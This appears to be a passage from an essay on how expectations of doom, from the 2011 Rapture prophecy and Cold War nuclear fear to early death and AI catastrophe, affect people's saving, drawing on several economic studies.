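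The Adventists' answers don't show which rule they followed either, although on average they saw a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetimes. Spread over thirty years, that is a yearly risk of 1.7%, or about 0.13% in four weeks, which should add only a cent to the $7. For money due in thirty years, someone who weighed those odds should have asked for two-thirds more than someone who planned only for survival. Researchers could learn much more about retirement saving from an offer like that, but they can't easily make one.

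The followers seemed to refuse the later money regardless of how much refusing cost them. The researchers flipped coins to decide whether a participant's choice would count, with a 50% chance for some people and 6% for others. Someone who accepted every amount above $5 could expect about $79 if the choice counted, so refusing them all cost about $37 on average in the first group and under $5 in the second. Both groups refused. Augenblick and colleagues caution that their sample was small, and research ethics rules stopped them from offering sums such as $5,000. The strictest believers may also be missing, because some people refused to take part in what looked to them like gambling or work on the Sabbath.

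A religious believer also has a reason to refuse the $500 that people worried about AI don't have. In the researchers' model, people choose to believe because they expect God to reward belief, so taking the money might have felt like a failure of faith. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is 98% likely can save for the other 2% without fear of losing a divine reward.

### Where the believers' money went

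The experiment measured how much the followers valued money they would receive later, not what they did with their savings. News reports described believers who emptied their bank accounts or wound down their businesses, and several participants told the researchers that they were making similar decisions.

Little of this resembled the lavish party Alice might have thrown. Most of the followers in the sample had spent a lot of their time warning other people. Family Radio paid for 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries and sent caravans of vehicles across North America, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Expecting the end gave people a reason to spend soon, but much of the money went toward other people's salvation. This spending was more like Jeff Kaufman's donations than a long holiday.

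The followers' reaction to being wrong matters to anyone who plans to revise her savings over time. Augenblick and colleagues collected 1,538 messages from the believers' online forum, from the month before the date and the month after. A few hours after the Rapture was due to begin, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem instead. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time, which allowed another hour. New dates kept appearing until May 23, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place.

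The Millerites, an earlier American movement, also postponed the end. They expected Judgment Day in 1843, then in March 1844, and leaders of one branch later chose 1874, 1878 and 1881. The earlier calculation, in which a worker's chance of reaching retirement rises to 71% after fifteen years without a catastrophe, assumes that he treats those years as evidence about the risk. If he instead postponed the date each time it passed and kept the same odds, he would never go back to saving normally.

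### Saving in the Cold War

Nuclear war is a closer match to AI risk than a prophecy is, because people feared it for decades without expecting it on a particular date. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher. That is a yearly risk of at least 6.7%, the same minimum that Nate Soares's odds imply for AI. By 1989, only 29% put the chance that high.

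The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that fear of nuclear war had reduced saving. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982) tested this on the American private saving rate since the Second World War. He argued there and in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) that a greater threat shortens the future people expect to have, so they are less willing to put off spending. This is much like the reasoning behind the growth rule. The 1982 tests all found a large effect, though Slemrod didn't consider them conclusive. One difficulty is that the threat of war rose and fell only a few times in those decades, while taxes, pensions and the ages of the population were changing too.

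In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, he then compared twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984, using Gallup surveys from each. Where 10 percent more of the population thought a world war was likely, the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, holding other influences on saving constant.

That number is too large to take at face value. Suppose 10 more people in every 100 come to expect a war, and only those people change their behaviour. To lower the country's saving rate by 4.1 points, they would have to cut their saving by an average of 41% of their income. Few people save that much, so most would have to run down their savings or borrow heavily. The estimate also implies that the American saving rate should have risen by about 9 points between 1983 and 1989, as fear of war subsided, but it was no higher at the end of the decade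 than in 1983. Perhaps countries that feared war more also differed in some way that the comparison did not account for.

Evidence about individuals avoids some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who professed more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings, as opposed to running them down. They also had less ambitious plans for future saving relative to what they were already saving. The link remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

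The survey still can't show that fear caused the low saving. People who have just run up debts may feel gloomy about everything, including the chance of war, and personality questions wouldn't fully capture that. But people who feared only being poorer after a war would have saved more, not less. In Barro's model, people save more if they expect a disaster that halves output, and less if they expect the end of the world. Americans in 1990 acted more as though a war would kill them or destroy their savings.

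In these studies, the feared event could have killed savers' children along with them, so leaving money to heirs was a weak reason to save. But Chow and colleagues point out that a full nuclear war might not kill everyone, and they see the findings as closer to research on economic disasters than to research on extinction.

Chow and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that Americans who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved more, but Russett and Slemrod found that they saved less. Chow and colleagues had reported this result correctly in an earlier forum post on interest rates. Readers who know these studies only through the 2023 paper may want to check the originals.

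### When only one person dies

Chow and colleagues searched for evidence that interest rates respond to the risk of extinction and found essentially none. They put more weight on studies of people who expect to die early. But when one person dies, the rest of the world survives, including any children who might inherit.

People who expect to die young have less reason to spend their savings if they have heirs. Suppose, as before, that a dollar adds 1 unit of wellbeing if a woman spends it today and 2 units if she saves it and lives to retire, and that she has a 40% chance of living that long. If she dies early and her children inherit the dollar, she values that at 1.5 units. Saving is then worth 1.7 units on average, so she should save. If she would die early only in a catastrophe that kills everyone, nobody inherits, saving is worth 0.8 units on average, and she should spend. So if people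 save less when they expect to die young, even though someone could inherit, they should cut saving by more when they expect everyone to die.

People who expect to die sooner do seem to save less. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), in *YOLO*, surveyed people about their chances of survival and found that the young are too pessimistic and the old too optimistic. When the researchers put those beliefs into a standard model of lifetime spending, young people saved 26% less and retirees used up their savings 27% more slowly than when the model used true death rates. The beliefs also made the model fit data on actual spending much better. Chow and colleagues found that Americans who are pessimistic about their survival have lower savings rates, even after allowing for their attitude to risk, cognitive ability and social background.

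An earlier version of the paper gives an example. A 28-year-old man has a 99.4% chance of living another five years, but Heimer and colleagues found that he typically puts it at 92.8%. His yearly risk of death is about 0.1%, and he acts as though it were 1.5%. The difference is as large as the yearly risk for someone who expects AI doom within ten years with 13% probability. A young person with moderate fears about AI may therefore already be saving too little for a more ordinary reason, and would do well to look up the true death rates before adding a charge for doom. (The pessimism doesn't last. A 68-year-old with a 71.4% chance of reaching 78 puts it at 82.4%.)

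The 26% is the output of a model, and pessimists might save little for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Malawi offers a better test because an outside event changed how long people could expect to live. Clinics there began offering antiretroviral therapy, which keeps people with HIV alive, in different places at different times. Baranov and Kohler's *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* compares families who had access to the treatment with similar families who didn't yet. People saved more and spent more on education where the treatment was available.

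A longer life gives people more old age to pay for, but it can also give them more working years to earn the money, so saving could have fallen instead.

Patients who recover can work again, and their relatives no longer have to nurse them, so families might have saved more because they had more money. But in an earlier draft, Baranov and Kohler found the strongest effects among people who did not have HIV, and neither better health nor less time spent nursing relatives explained the results. These people had become less afraid of dying. Someone who weighs the odds would save more as the danger recedes, just as people who recommend spending predict that someone expecting doom would spend more.

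### Education is not saving

Much of the other evidence Chow and colleagues gathered is about education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills at around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. After 1946, far fewer mothers in Sri Lanka died in childbirth, and years of schooling rose by 3% for every extra year of life expectancy.

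The commenter who doubted that people spend lavishly before a catastrophe called this a red herring. Someone who expects to die at 60 has fewer years to benefit from a degree, so it makes sense to value it less. But she might put the money into a house or business her family could keep, and spend no more on herself than before. A person who leaves college may also start earning sooner and save some of the wages.

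The objection is right about Huntington's disease, where the evidence covers educational degrees but not spending. It is weaker for Malawi. If people who feared dying had been moving money from education into savings for their families, their savings should have fallen when the treatment arrived and the fear eased. Instead, savings and spending on education rose together, so families must have earned more or spent less on other things. In another Malawian study that Chow and colleagues cite, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them how long they could expect to live. Heirs can inherit livestock, so a wish to provide for them can't explain why people invested less while they were pessimistic.

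No investment would outlive the investor in an AI catastrophe. A person certain of doom who stopped paying for a degree could only spend the money or give it away. The commenter has found a real weakness in the evidence from individual deaths, but that weakness would disappear in an AI catastrophe, the case the evidence is meant to help us understand.

### Acting on a belief and being right

The fact that people act as though they weigh the odds doesn't show that they should. A 28-year-old who overestimates his chance of dying and saves too little is acting sensibly on a false belief, and so were Camping's followers if they were certain. Someone could also hold accurate beliefs and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Studies of behaviour can measure how much people with a given belief save, but deciding whether that amount is right takes an argument like the one about Alice's $5 million.

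Choices about small payments are a particularly poor guide to how people should value the future. The typical Adventist expected no doomsday that month, yet treated $7 in four weeks as equal to $5 now. If that discount rate applied all year, $1 due next year would be worth only about one cent today, and no Adventist would pay into a pension. The trouble of keeping a check for a month, or slight distrust of the strangers offering the money, probably explains most of the discount.

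The same commenter doubted that people would spend before doomsday, reasoning that evolution should favor those who plan for survival. The evidence from Malawi and the Cold War suggests that many people do save less when they expect to die. But natural selection has had plenty of time to shape how people respond to their own deaths and none to shape how they respond to extinction, so their habits are weak evidence of what is wise when facing extinction.

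### Whether AI is like a prophecy or a war

*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) argues that beliefs about AI should affect many decisions about the future, and through them the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI, such as US government bonds. But a bond price combines the beliefs of everyone who trades, and some traders may have no view on AI. In the comments on Chow and colleagues' forum post, one reader thought that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". Another found that hard to believe, given how much attention AI gets and how much money a correct view could make.

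The forum users who changed their saving because of AI volunteered their stories, so, like the six specialists, they are a poor guide to what other people do. One commenter noted in 2023 that few people who expected transformative AI soon seemed to be betting money on it. Perhaps they didn't really believe it, had no savings to bet, or thought, like the shrewd investor, that a winning bet would pay out too late to enjoy.

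Camping's prophecy and nuclear war both gave people a reason to save less. AI can also give them a reason to save more, because it might take their jobs and leave them alive. Adam Gleave saves more for this reason. In Maresca's model, people who expect AI to reward the wealthy race to build up capital before it arrives. Maresca doesn't test this prediction on real households, but nothing in the prophecy experiment or the Cold War surveys resembles it.

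A survey that asked people only how worried they were about AI could therefore mislead. Suppose half of the worried households fear extinction and cut their saving by a fifth, while the other half fear unemployment and raise theirs by a fifth. If both groups had saved the same amount before, the average wouldn't change, and a researcher might conclude that beliefs about AI don't affect saving. To find the effect, researchers would have to ask separately how likely people think extinction, unemployment and shared wealth are by a given date. They should also follow the same households for several years, because people who worry a great deal may always have saved differently. The same doubt applies to the 1990 telephone surveys, whose respondents may have feared war because they were already in financial trouble.
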